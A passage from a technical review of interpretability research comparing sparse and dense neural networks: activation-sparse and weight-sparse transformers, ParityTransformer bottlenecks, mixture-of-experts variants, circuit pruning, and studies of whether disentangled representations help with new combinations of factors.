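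The team trained 35 small models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. All the models had five layers and passed lists of 256 activations between them. Each MLP had $256M$ neurons, and $M$ ranged from 1 to 64. $K$ was 8, 16, 32 or 64, or there was no limit, which made the model dense. A simple formula fitted the final validation losses well ($R^2 = 0.944$):

$$L = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}$$

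Both exponents are small, so large changes in width or sparsity have modest effects. Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by $8^{0.015}$, an increase of about 3%. To cancel it, the width has to grow by a factor $r$ with $r^{0.038} = 8^{0.015}$, which gives

$$r = 8^{0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3$$

An eightfold cut in active neurons therefore requires little more than twice the width. At the extremes of the exponents' 95% confidence intervals, the required width increases by a factor of between about 1.9 and 3.0. All 35 models used the same random seed, so these intervals do not include the variation between repeated training runs.

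The factor of 2.3 applies to a network that is already sparse. The factor was larger for moving from a dense network to a sparse one. The team's main model has $M = 32$ and $K = 8$, so eight of its 8,192 neurons per layer are active at a time, and its loss is 1.466. The dense model with the same loss has $M = 4$, or 1,024 neurons per layer, so the sparse model needed eight times the width.

Even with few active neurons, the network still does most of this extra computation, because it has to calculate every activation to find the eight largest. In the dense model, each MLP performs about 524,000 multiplications per token, half of them before the activation function and half after. In the sparse model, the first half alone takes about 2.1 million. Even if the second half skipped every inactive neuron, the sparse MLP would perform about four times as many multiplications as the dense one.

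The formula also can't show whether sparse and dense networks approach the same limit. It implies that the loss falls towards zero as width grows, which is impossible because no model can predict every word of a story. The formula describes the widths that the team tested, and a limit might appear only at larger widths.

### What the extra width buys

Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, describe 100 randomly chosen neurons from each network. The model then used each description to decide which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.5.

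| Model | Neurons per layer | Active neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | no limit | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Width alone made neurons somewhat easier to describe, but most of the gain came from limiting the number of active neurons. The test favoured passages that activated a neuron strongly, so it may miss unrelated responses at low activation. This was also one of the problems with SoLU's evaluation. The team also inspected 20 randomly chosen neurons at several activation levels and found a recognisable concept for each, such as loud noises or the lesson at the end of a story.

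The sparse model's predictions were also easier to trace. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it gave "eat" a probability of 98%. When the team switched off all but 11 of the network's neurons, "eat" kept about 95% of that probability. They repeated this with 15 more prompts, and 12 neurons were typically enough. But for some prompts, other neurons could also produce the answer. In a prompt that ended in "mirror", removing the three neurons that could produce the word by themselves left about 90% of its probability.

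Widening the network lowered the loss, but some of the extra width was wasted. In the main model, 3.5% of neurons were dead, meaning they practically never fired on the validation set. Doubling the width raised this to 22.9%, even though the team gave inactive neurons new random weights every 1,000 training steps.

Instead of training a sparse network, a designer could keep the dense one and fit a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to it. Korznikov and colleagues could test how well SAEs recover a network's features because they knew which vectors their sparse model used. They trained an SAE on the output of one layer, with the correct number of latents and the correct number active at a time. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's true output vector and the closest SAE direction was only 0.465, where 1 would be a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict the MLP's output from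 its input, reached 0.709. Neither method fully recovered the sparse network's vectors, which is one argument for making networks sparse during training.

### Compressing a sparse layer into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues also used features learned from text to test the idea that superposition is a small network simulating a larger one. They trained a dense MLP to copy the outputs of one layer of their sparse model, using an eighth as many neurons as that layer. The dense MLP's normalised squared error was 7.8%.

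They then measured how active each student neuron was, on average, when a given teacher neuron was active, and the reverse. About 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of the response to a typical teacher neuron, while about 150 teacher neurons accounted for 80% of the teacher activity that accompanied a typical student neuron. This fits the difference in width, since if each of the 8,192 teacher neurons corresponds to 20 of the 1,024 student neurons, each student neuron corresponds to 160 teacher neurons on average.

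One student neuron combined four unrelated teacher neurons, which handled body-part words after "own", verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in" after "together", and time expressions after "upon". The weights showed the same mixing. The team averaged the weight vectors of all the teacher neurons associated with a student neuron, giving stronger associations more weight. This average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the student neuron's weights, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs.

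The count of 150 may overstate the number of features per neuron, because it is based on which neurons are active together. If two teacher neurons often fire on the same words, both will appear to drive the same student neurons, even if only one does. This also weakens the finding that teacher neurons which often fire together use similar sets of student neurons, since the method would produce some similarity anyway.

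The experiment shows that a dense layer can approximate the output of a sparse one eight times as wide, and that its neurons become polysemantic when it does. It does not show that ordinary dense networks learn the same features, because the student was trained only to copy a sparse teacher. The team also did not report how the 7.8% error would affect the model's predictions, so the experiment does not establish how much the smaller layer would raise the language model's loss.

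### Sparse bottlenecks between layers

A designer can restrict what passes between the parts of a network instead of limiting the neurons. In *Codebook Features* (2023), Tamkin, Taufeeque and colleagues fine-tuned existing networks so that the activations at each layer had to be a sum of a few vectors from a learned list called a codebook. They reported only a small loss of performance. Wide codebooks need a lot of memory and compute, however, because the network has to store a long list of vectors for every layer and compare its activations with all of them.

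Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, reduced this overhead by fixing the vectors in advance instead of learning them. Their ParityTransformer has a bottleneck before every MLP, which represents the incoming activations as a sum of a few directions from a set of tens of thousands. They assume that it hardly matters which directions are used as long as they are nearly perpendicular, because training can adapt the rest of the network to them. They therefore chose directions that a computer can generate quickly.

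Each direction has a number, and the network computes the direction from that number's binary digits. All coordinates have the same magnitude, and the sign of each depends on a fixed selection of the digits. The sign is positive if the selection contains an even number of ones and negative if it contains an odd number. For direction 5, which is 101 in binary, a coordinate that uses the first and third digits is positive because both are ones, while a coordinate that uses the second and third is negative because only one of them is. With a suitable choice of digits, no two directions in the 1.3-billion-parameter model have a cosine similarity above about 0.04.

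The network also compares its activations with only some of the directions. In the two-level version, the first level consists of the individual coordinates, which the network can read off directly, and it keeps 16 of them. Each of these is linked to a fixed group of directions in the second level. The network searches only those groups and keeps 32 more directions. The MLP then receives the sum of these 48 directions, each multiplied by its score.

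A ParityTransformer feature is a direction in the input to an MLP. The neurons inside the MLP are unrestricted, so they may still be polysemantic. The team also found that positive and negative scores for the same direction usually had unrelated meanings, and counted the two signs as separate features in its interpretability tests.

### The price of the ParityTransformer

The ParityTransformers needed far more training text than dense models to reach a similar loss. At 1.3 billion parameters, the ParityTransformer trained on 20 billion tokens and the dense model on 3 billion, a ratio of 6.7. Each token also took 1.22 times as long to process, so total processing time was about 8 times that of the dense model. At 0.2 billion parameters, the ratios were 9.4 and 1.47, or about 14 times in total. Mack and colleagues give a range of 8–14 times for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but by their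 own measurements the upper figure belongs to the smaller model. They estimate that training networks with sparse weights takes far more compute than training ParityTransformers.

These figures suggest that the relative increase in compute shrinks as models grow, the opposite of the trend with SoLU. But they cover only two sizes, and the dense models were not trained under the same conditions. The small dense model stopped after 2.13 billion tokens of a schedule planned for 10 billion. At the larger size, a dense model that stopped early in a long schedule needed 6.82 billion tokens, while one that completed a short schedule needed only 3 billion. A small dense model with a well-chosen schedule might also have needed fewer tokens, in which case the true compute ratio at that size is above 14.

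The table compares models whose validation losses are within about 1% of each other. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short text. In LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage, which requires information from earlier in the passage. Both scores are percentages. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Model | Validation loss | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | Perplexity on the Pile |
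|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B dense | 2.828 | 37.0 | 29.3 | 18.23 |
| 1.3B ParityTransformer | 2.808 | 38.5 | 31.1 | 17.65 |
| 1.3B ParityTransformer, extra loss terms | 2.842 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 18.56 |
| 0.2B dense | 3.135 | 34.6 | 22.9 | 26.43 |
| 0.2B ParityTransformer, two levels | 3.158 | 35.0 | 21.9 | 24.57 |
| 0.2B ParityTransformer, three levels | 3.133 | 36.0 | 23.3 | 25.89 |

Mack and colleagues write that ParityTransformers match or beat the dense models on every measure. This is true of the plain 1.3-billion-parameter version and the small version with three levels. But the large version with extra loss terms scored 2.9 points lower than the dense model on LAMBADA, and the small version with two levels scored 1 point lower.

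The large version with extra loss terms is an important exception because the team used it for most of their interpretability tests. One term encourages feature scores to vary widely, and the other encourages the bottleneck to preserve its input. Adding both lowered the LAMBADA score by 4.7 points but raised the validation loss by only 0.034. Two networks with nearly the same loss can therefore differ noticeably on a particular task.

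The ParityTransformer's interpretability results were mixed. Changing a model's answers on three simple tasks took fewer edits to the ParityTransformer's features than to SAE features from a dense model. The ParityTransformer's features were also slightly better for probing, but a language model's descriptions of them were less accurate, scoring 0.796 compared with 0.859 and 0.891 for two kinds of SAE.

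Mack and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck imposes no obvious ceiling on capability, but they base this on matching dense models at an early stage of training. They had planned to train one dense model of the larger size on 26 billion tokens, and a dense model reached the target loss after 3 billion. A stronger test would be to train the dense model to the end of the longer schedule and then see whether a ParityTransformer could catch up with more tokens or parameters. If the extra cost stayed near 8 times, there would be much stronger support for the view that sparsity makes training more expensive without limiting capability. At the present scale, the cost is small in absolute terms. Training the larger ParityTransformer took about 160 GPU-hours and cost about $640.

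### Making width cheaper with experts

Most of the Sparse Transformer's extra computation goes to determining which neurons to keep. A mixture-of-experts model can avoid much of this by replacing the single MLP in a layer with several, called experts, and using a small router to select which ones process each token. The network has many neurons but computes only those in the selected experts. An ordinary expert is still a dense MLP, so routing alone does not guarantee that few neurons are active.

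Yang and colleagues designed a version called MoE-X for interpretability. It uses ReLU in each expert, and its router favours the experts with the fewest estimated active neurons. The router estimates this number from the average and spread of each expert's weights, because calculating every expert's activations would lose the compute saved by running only a few experts. About 166 neurons were active on average with ReLU, compared with about 4,091 with GELU, a smoother function that rarely gives exactly zero.

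In the chess experiments, MoE-X had a validation loss of 0.211, compared with 0.213 for a dense model with the same number of active parameters. On the measure where SoLU had done badly, MoE-X scored 0.428 and the dense model 0.356. Most of this gain came from using experts, since an ordinary mixture-of-experts model scored 0.424. MoE-X's special design helped more on a second measure, which tests how well the whole board can be reconstructed from the neurons. MoE-X scored 0.840 on it, the ordinary mixture 0.734 and the dense model 0.608. MoE-X also started from the weights of a trained dense model, and comparing active parameters does not account for that earlier training.

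On ordinary text, MoE-X had lower perplexity than dense GPT-2 models on all four test collections, but it also had about one and a half times as many active parameters and many more in total. A fairer comparison is with ordinary mixture-of-experts models of the same size. Across two sizes and four collections, MoE-X had lower perplexity than these models in three of eight cases, with results ranging from 3.7 points worse to 1.4 points better. So a designer who has already decided to use experts may lose little performance by making the experts' neurons sparser. The main drawback is the memory needed to hold all the experts.

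### What the comparisons leave out

These experiments mostly measure average loss and scores on standard tests. Korznikov and colleagues tested only on held-out children's stories from the training distribution. Elhage and colleagues used a wider range of tests, but the models with comparable scores were the ones in which LayerNorm may have restored superposition. Average loss is also a weak test of rare features, because if a feature appears once in a million tokens, a network could handle it badly with almost no effect on the average.

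Evidence on unfamiliar data is limited. Mack and colleagues trained their models on educational web pages and also tested them on the Pile, a large, varied text collection. Three of the four ParityTransformers had lower perplexity on the Pile than the dense model of the same size. The small version with two levels did best relative to its dense counterpart, even though its validation loss was slightly higher. The ParityTransformers were trained on about seven to nine times as much text, so they may handle shifted data better, or the extra variety in their training text could explain the result. A loss-matched comparison can't easily separate these explanations, because a dense model trained on the same text would have had a lower validation loss.

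Mack and colleagues also tested steering, which means adding or strengthening features to push a model's writing towards a chosen topic, such as religion or space. Strong steering usually makes text less fluent, perhaps because it creates combinations of activations that did not occur in training. The ParityTransformer stayed fluent at higher steering strengths than a dense model steered with SAE features. Mack and colleagues suggest that later bottlenecks remove the unusual parts of the altered activations. But they steered the ParityTransformer at many layers and the dense model at only one, using the method that worked better for each, so the difference in fluency might come partly from how they steered the models.

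A limit on active neurons could also hurt performance on unfamiliar inputs. The Sparse Transformer has at most eight active neurons per layer for each token, however complicated the sentence is. If a new combination of features needed 12, TopK would remove the four weakest, which might include the detail that made the input unusual. A dense network would keep all 12 features, but they might interfere with each other. Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 of their models, so researchers could compare these two kinds of error by testing the sparse model and its loss-matched dense counterpart on stories with unfamiliar combinations of characters and events.

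## Networks with few non-zero weights: what they gain and lose

A network with few active neurons can still have a connection between every pair of units in neighbouring layers. Weight-sparse training removes most of those connections. Jermyn and colleagues removed connections at random in their toy networks, and dense networks did better with the same amount of computation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead let training determine which connections to keep.

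### How the training works

Most of the models are eight-layer transformers that pass lists of 2,048 activations between layers. They learn to predict the next token of Python code. Training uses AdamW, a standard method that adjusts all the weights slightly at each step. After each step, the team keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share of weights kept is the same for every matrix and usually falls steadily over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

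A weight that has become zero can become non-zero again, because training still calculates an error signal for it and the next adjustment may make it large enough to keep. The team also limits activations, so that about one in four is non-zero wherever a part of the network reads or writes information. A stricter limit worsened the trade-off between loss and interpretability.

Having few connections makes a network less likely to spread a concept over many units. Suppose ten neurons depend on whether the current token is inside a string of text. If a single unit carries this information, the ten neurons need ten connections to receive it. If the information is spread over eight units, they need 80. A dense network has those connections anyway, but a sparse one has to take the extra 70 from other uses.

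### Smaller circuits at the same loss

A circuit is the part of a network that performs a particular task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two next tokens. In one, it closes a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to track whether a variable contains a set or a string.

For each task, a pruning algorithm searches for the smallest group of nodes, or circuit, that can reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. A node can be a neuron, a single channel in an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the list of numbers passed between layers. The algorithm deletes a node by fixing its activation at its average over the training data (mean ablation). The team measures a circuit's size by its number of edges, the non-zero weights that connect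 its nodes.

The sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. Deleting everything outside a circuit preserved performance on its task, while deleting only the circuit severely reduced that performance.

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero raised the loss and made the circuits smaller. This supports the view that sparsity worsens performance at a fixed size. But making the network wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same lowered the loss and also made the circuits smaller. A wider network has more possible places for its connections and fewer connections per neuron. Training for longer also lowered the loss, but it generally made the circuits larger.

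### A circuit that fits in a diagram

The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. It begins with two neurons in the first MLP. One activates on both kinds of opening quotation mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other has a positive activation for a double quotation mark and a negative one for a single quotation mark.

An attention head in a later layer then copies the type of the opening quotation mark to the end of the string, so the model can close the string with the same type. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and copies a value from the positions that match best. In this circuit, the query is nearly constant and the key comes from the neuron that detects quotation marks, so the opening mark matches best. The value comes from the neuron that distinguishes the types of quotation mark.

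This circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the two attention channels to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues found that some nodes had the same meaning across all the training data and others did not. In one example, which they acknowledge they picked for its clarity, a node was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere.

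The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. One possible reason is that a little superposition is useful even when weights are sparse. Another is that the models were too narrow. They had thousands of units per layer, while a sparse autoencoder may have millions of latents.

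### Whether pruning finds the right circuit

A circuit can solve a task even if the full network doesn't use that circuit. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer models on simple stories and largely reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. On one of three tasks, though, one of the three sparse models did not have smaller circuits than the dense model.

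Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which it should follow a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods" with "is" if the name is male and "when" if it is female. A circuit of about 30 nodes was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she" as the answers, needed about ten nodes. It is mildly reassuring that the nonsense task needed more, but the model had no reason to learn that task at all.

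Another experiment tested whether a pruned circuit behaves like the full model on new inputs. In a prompt such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the right answer is "him", because it refers to Leo, the first person named. Drori pruned with prompts in which the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by outputting the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name.

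The full model was right 89% of the time on such prompts and 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must usually have relied on the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 found a circuit with a low enough loss, but many of these circuits relied on the second name and almost always failed when the genders matched. Predictions of how the full model generalises based on those circuits would have been badly wrong.

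Drori attributes the problem to the pruning algorithm, not to sparse training. Drori's version also set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average value, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The problem may therefore be less severe in the OpenAI circuits. A more direct check is to predict a failure from a circuit and see whether the unpruned model fails that way.

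### The bracket-counting failure

Gao and colleagues describe a circuit that determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It first detects every opening bracket. An attention head then averages this signal over all the tokens so far, which gives a measure of how deeply the list is nested. A second head compares the average with a threshold, and the model predicts two closing brackets if the average is above it.

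If there have been $b$ opening brackets in $n$ tokens, the signal is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{b}{n}$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets gives 0.2 and a flat list with one gives 0.1, so the circuit classifies both correctly. After 20 tokens, the nested list also gives 0.1, so the circuit wrongly classifies it as flat.

The circuit therefore predicts two errors. The model should close a flat list twice when a comment before it contains an unmatched opening bracket, and it should close a very long nested list only once. Both errors occurred. The team confirmed the second in the unpruned model, where the errors varied with the strength of the nesting signal, so that result holds whether or not pruning found the whole mechanism.

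Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so sparse weights did not cause the sparse model's weakness on these unfamiliar inputs. Sparsity did allow researchers to see the weakness in the circuit and work out which inputs would expose it. This is some of the most direct evidence available on how weight sparsity affects generalisation, and it gives no sign of a disadvantage.

This is still only one task. The team found the weakness in a sparse model and then looked for it in dense ones, and sparse models could still have other weaknesses that dense models lack. There is some broader evidence of similarity, since sparse and dense models largely had difficulty predicting the same tokens. The correlation was about as strong as between two dense models with different random seeds, but it concerns ordinary prediction, not unfamiliar inputs.

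The dense models may also have failed for a different reason. An attention head has a fixed total amount of attention, so any head that spreads it evenly gives each token less as the text gets longer. A dense model could have this problem even if its circuit were quite different.

Circuits in dense and weight-sparse models are difficult to compare directly. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained both kinds of transformer to predict steps of simple proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The overlap between groups of connections in a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero was low and sometimes close to chance. The overlap between the models' ten highest-scoring attention heads was much higher, but it fell sharply when the researchers broke tied scores at random.

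In Sheng and Fu's experiments, training on the same proofs in more varied formats, with the same number of tokens, reduced average accuracy, especially in the 75%-sparse model. The total number of weights was fixed, so the sparse model's loss could reflect a shortage of capacity that a wider model would not have. Sheng and Fu also trained 90%-sparse models but do not single them out as especially affected, so the loss may not simply increase with sparsity.

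### What individual weights do

Circuits describe how a network performs tasks that a researcher has chosen in advance. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead asked whether a person could understand a single weight across all the text a model processes. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then wrote up to 100 short rules as Python functions to describe where the weight mattered.

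To test a rule $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and calculated

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{CE_f - CE_0}{CE_\varnothing - CE_0}$$

Here $CE_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $CE_\varnothing$ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and $CE_f$ is the loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies. If removing the weight raises the loss from 2.340 to 2.344, and restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.341, the recovery is 0.75, which was the lowest score that counted as a success.

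A rule that applied to every token would recover the whole effect but explain nothing, so the researchers rejected rules that applied to more than half of the tokens. They also rejected any rule if restoring the weight where the rule did not apply recovered more than a quarter of the effect.

The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights with a successful rule. The last column counts only weights whose rules succeeded reliably across ten samples of new text. The first model is one of OpenAI's sparse models, and the last belongs to the Pythia family.

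| Model | Text used to write the rule | One sample of new text | Reliable on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. Each weight in a dense model usually has a smaller effect, which is harder to measure, but the sparse models also did better when the weights compared had effects of similar size.

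Some rules are very specific. For example, one weight in the OpenAI model matters at the Python keywords "import" and "from". A neuron that responds to numbers has nine non-zero input weights, and several have separate rules for numbers with one, two or three digits. But most non-zero weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule. The method probably underestimates how many are interpretable, because its rules mostly depend on one token and its neighbours and cannot easily express a condition such as being inside a string.

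A successful rule identifies when a weight matters, but not what the weight computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim drew all their new text from the same distribution as the text used to write the rules, so their results do not show whether a rule would hold on other kinds of text.

### The cost of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. That is far more than the 8 to 14 times that Mack and colleagues give for training a ParityTransformer.

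Much of the disadvantage comes from hardware. A matrix with a million weights, of which 1,000 are non-zero, needs only 1,000 multiplications in principle. But the fastest parts of a GPU, the kind of chip that trains most neural networks, multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, including the zeros. On Nvidia's H100, these parts can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. A program that skips the zeros has to use the slower parts, and the team found this worthwhile only when fewer than 1% of the weights were non-zero.

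Training these networks is also inefficient. Computing the weight updates still requires multiplying dense matrices, and AdamW stores information about every weight, including the zeros. The network starts dense and becomes sparse gradually, so a program that skips zeros would save little early in training. Many neurons also stop activating during training.

Gao and colleagues expect better methods to reduce some of these drawbacks. But they conclude that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the capabilities of the most advanced models, because even a specialised chip would need extra space for wiring that can connect any unit to any other. They have also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

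None of this shows that a large enough sparse network would generalise worse than a dense one. But sparse networks need at least 100 times as much compute, which makes this very hard to test. The loss-matched comparisons so far involve small models trained on code or simple stories, so they can't rule out a gap that appears only with more complex abilities.

### Bridges to dense models

One way to avoid this drawback is to keep using a dense model and train a sparse one to explain it. Gao and colleagues connect the two models with bridges before every attention layer and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse.

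The sparse model and the bridges train together. One part of the loss penalises errors in translation. Two others penalise hybrid models when their predictions differ from those of the original dense model. In these hybrids, the first layers come from the dense model and the rest from the sparse model, or the other way round. This pushes the sparse model to compute similar things to the dense model at each stage.

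The team tested whether changing one node in the sparse model would have the expected effect on the dense model. They gave a four-layer dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark. In its sparse partner, they changed one channel to the value it would have for a single quotation mark and used the bridge to translate this change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark.

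In a second test, the team changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. This also moved the dense model's prediction in the expected direction, but less strongly. The team chose both nodes by hand and calls the results preliminary. The tests show that the sparse model captured something about how the dense one represents these two features, but they don't show that it explains the whole computation.

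A dense model connected by bridges to a sparse partner keeps its performance and its polysemantic units, as it does with a sparse autoencoder. The sparse partner is still expensive to train, and training one to match a frontier model on all its training data would cost too much. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest training a sparse partner only on a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests.

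## Whether one unit per factor helps with new combinations

The oldest argument that single-feature codes help networks generalise is that they should help with new combinations of features. If a network represents shape with one unit and colour with another, it should handle a blue triangle after seeing only red triangles and blue squares. Researchers have tested this mainly on small networks and images of simple objects. The networks usually failed when whole groups of combinations were missing from training, even if every factor had its own unit.

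### Disentangled representations

A factor of variation is a way in which images can differ, such as shape, colour or position. Red is one value of the factor colour. A representation is disentangled if each factor has its own unit, so that changing an object's colour changes only one number. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023) point out in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* that some definitions let several units share a factor, as long as no unit tracks two. Common measures of disentanglement assume one unit per factor.

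The usual tool is the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns an image $x$ into a short list of slightly noisy latents $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the image from them. A common variant, the β-VAE, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution of latents, $q$, is from a fixed distribution $p$ in which the latents are independent. With $\beta = 1$ this is an ordinary VAE. A larger $\beta$ encourages independence more strongly, which tends to make different latents represent different factors. But Esmaeili, Bozkurt and colleagues (2018) note in *Structured Disentangled Representations* that it can also make the encoder discard information about the image.

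Esmaeili and colleagues reported that their VAE variant could reconstruct combinations missing from its training images, and credited this to disentanglement. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) objected in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* that the experiment did not vary how disentangled the network was, so a VAE with entangled latents might have done just as well.

### Withholding combinations from training

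Montero and colleagues therefore compared networks with different degrees of disentanglement on two artificial datasets, dSprites (white shapes on a black background) and 3D Shapes (a coloured object in a coloured room). A computer generates each image from a list of factor values, so researchers can choose which combinations to leave out.

The easiest test on dSprites divides the values of each of five factors into three groups, which gives $3^5 = 243$ combinations, and leaves out one combination, small ellipses at certain angles in the bottom-right corner. A harder test leaves out every square in the right half of the image, or about a sixth of the dataset. The network still sees squares on the left and other shapes on the right. The hardest test leaves out everything in the right half. Separate units may not help with that, because the network has to extrapolate to positions it has never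 seen.

The team trained six autoencoders, from an ordinary VAE to strongly regularised ones. All six reconstructed the withheld images in the easiest test, but none did in the other two, however disentangled they were. When asked for a square on the right, the more entangled networks tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there.

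A seventh network had no encoder, and its decoder received the true factor values directly, which are a perfectly disentangled code. It had a lower average error than the others, but it also failed to draw the missing combination.

Training on reconstruction might not be enough to make a network learn how factors combine, so the team also designed a task that requires it. The network receives two images and the name of a factor, and has to redraw the first image with that factor taken from the second. Networks that solved this task became highly disentangled without extra pressure from $\beta$. The table gives the disentanglement score, where 1 is perfect, and the reconstruction error (negative log-likelihood, so lower is better).

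| Test | Disentanglement | Error on training images | Error on withheld images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combination of all factors | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
| A whole range of combinations | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| Extrapolation | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

Montero and colleagues concluded that the networks succeed when the withheld images closely resemble ones from training, and that they do not recombine factors.

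*Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022), by contrast, credits disentanglement with better reconstructions of unseen pairs of colour and shape. Its baseline networks mostly got the colour right but often drew the shape that had appeared with that colour in training, which the paper interprets as a sign of entangled latents. But highly disentangled networks in the 2021 experiments made the same kind of mistake, so the mistake alone doesn't establish that the latents were entangled.

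### When factors share pixels

A failure to draw the right image could begin in the encoder or the decoder. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) examined the latents of networks that typically scored above 0.95 for disentanglement. The encoders misplaced unseen combinations of factors, shifting them towards the latents of combinations from training. Encoders trained with labels to output the true factor values made similar errors. So a network can give each factor its own output on every training image and still output the wrong values when the factors occur in a new combination.

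The networks did succeed with some combinations. On 3D Shapes, they correctly reconstructed rooms with a warm-coloured floor and a cold-coloured wall, which the team had withheld from training. They also succeeded on MPI3D, a dataset of objects on a robot arm, when the team withheld certain shapes against a salmon background.

In these cases the two factors affect different pixels. A network can learn the floor colour from one part of the image and the wall colour from another, so each part is familiar even when the combination is new. But shape and position together determine which pixels are white, so the network has to infer what a square looks like in a position where none appeared in training. Montero and colleagues call such factors interactive.

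This distinction also explains an earlier success. Other researchers had found that a decoder designed to handle position well could cope with circles in the middle of the image even when none had appeared there in training. Montero and colleagues reproduced this result, but the same design failed when they used both squares and triangles and withheld only one of the shapes from the middle.

The successes are limited evidence that disentanglement helps. When factors don't interact, the task is easy because the network can learn each factor from its own pixels, without learning how the factors combine.

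### Reading factors from the code

Mahon and colleagues argued that reconstructions are a poor way to judge a representation because they also depend on the decoder, so they tested the encoder with a classification task. They withheld every image with a particular shape and size, trained a network on the rest, then trained a small classifier to predict the factors from its latents. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with randomly chosen test images.

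The table shows the results for the β-VAE and for MTD, a method that uses labels to assign groups of units to factors. The scores are percentages adjusted for chance, so 0 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset and factor | β-VAE, new combinations | β-VAE, random test images | MTD, new combinations | MTD, random test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, shape | 0.0 | 82.4 | 0.0 | 99.7 |
| dSprites, size | 61.6 | 66.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
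| 3D Shapes, shape | 33.0 | 96.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| 3D Shapes, size | 67.7 | 96.9 | 0.5 | 100.0 |
| MPI3D, shape | 89.0 | 90.5 | 23.3 | 99.8 |
| MPI3D, size | 3.7 | 77.4 | 0.0 | 95.0 |

MTD was almost perfect on random test images but failed almost completely on new combinations, a problem that an ordinary held-out test would have missed. The β-VAE often preserved one factor but lost the other. When both had to be right, the β-VAE scored 0 on dSprites, 14.8 on 3D Shapes and 2.3 on MPI3D.

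The classifier might have contributed to the poor results. It never saw the withheld combination either, so it could have learned that a certain size rules out a certain shape. Mahon and colleagues tried a linear classifier, which they argue could not learn such a rule, and it usually did even worse. But linear classifiers were also much less accurate on ordinary images, so this test doesn't fully rule out the original classifier as a cause.

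Models with better disentanglement tended to perform better on new combinations. The strongest predictor was how accurately a single unit per factor could identify that factor, with a correlation of 0.85. Other measures had correlations between 0.11 and 0.72. This is the best evidence here that separate units help, and it contradicts the 2021 finding of no relationship. However, the correlations come from only six kinds of model, and performance on dSprites and MPI3D was so close to chance that there was little variation to predict.

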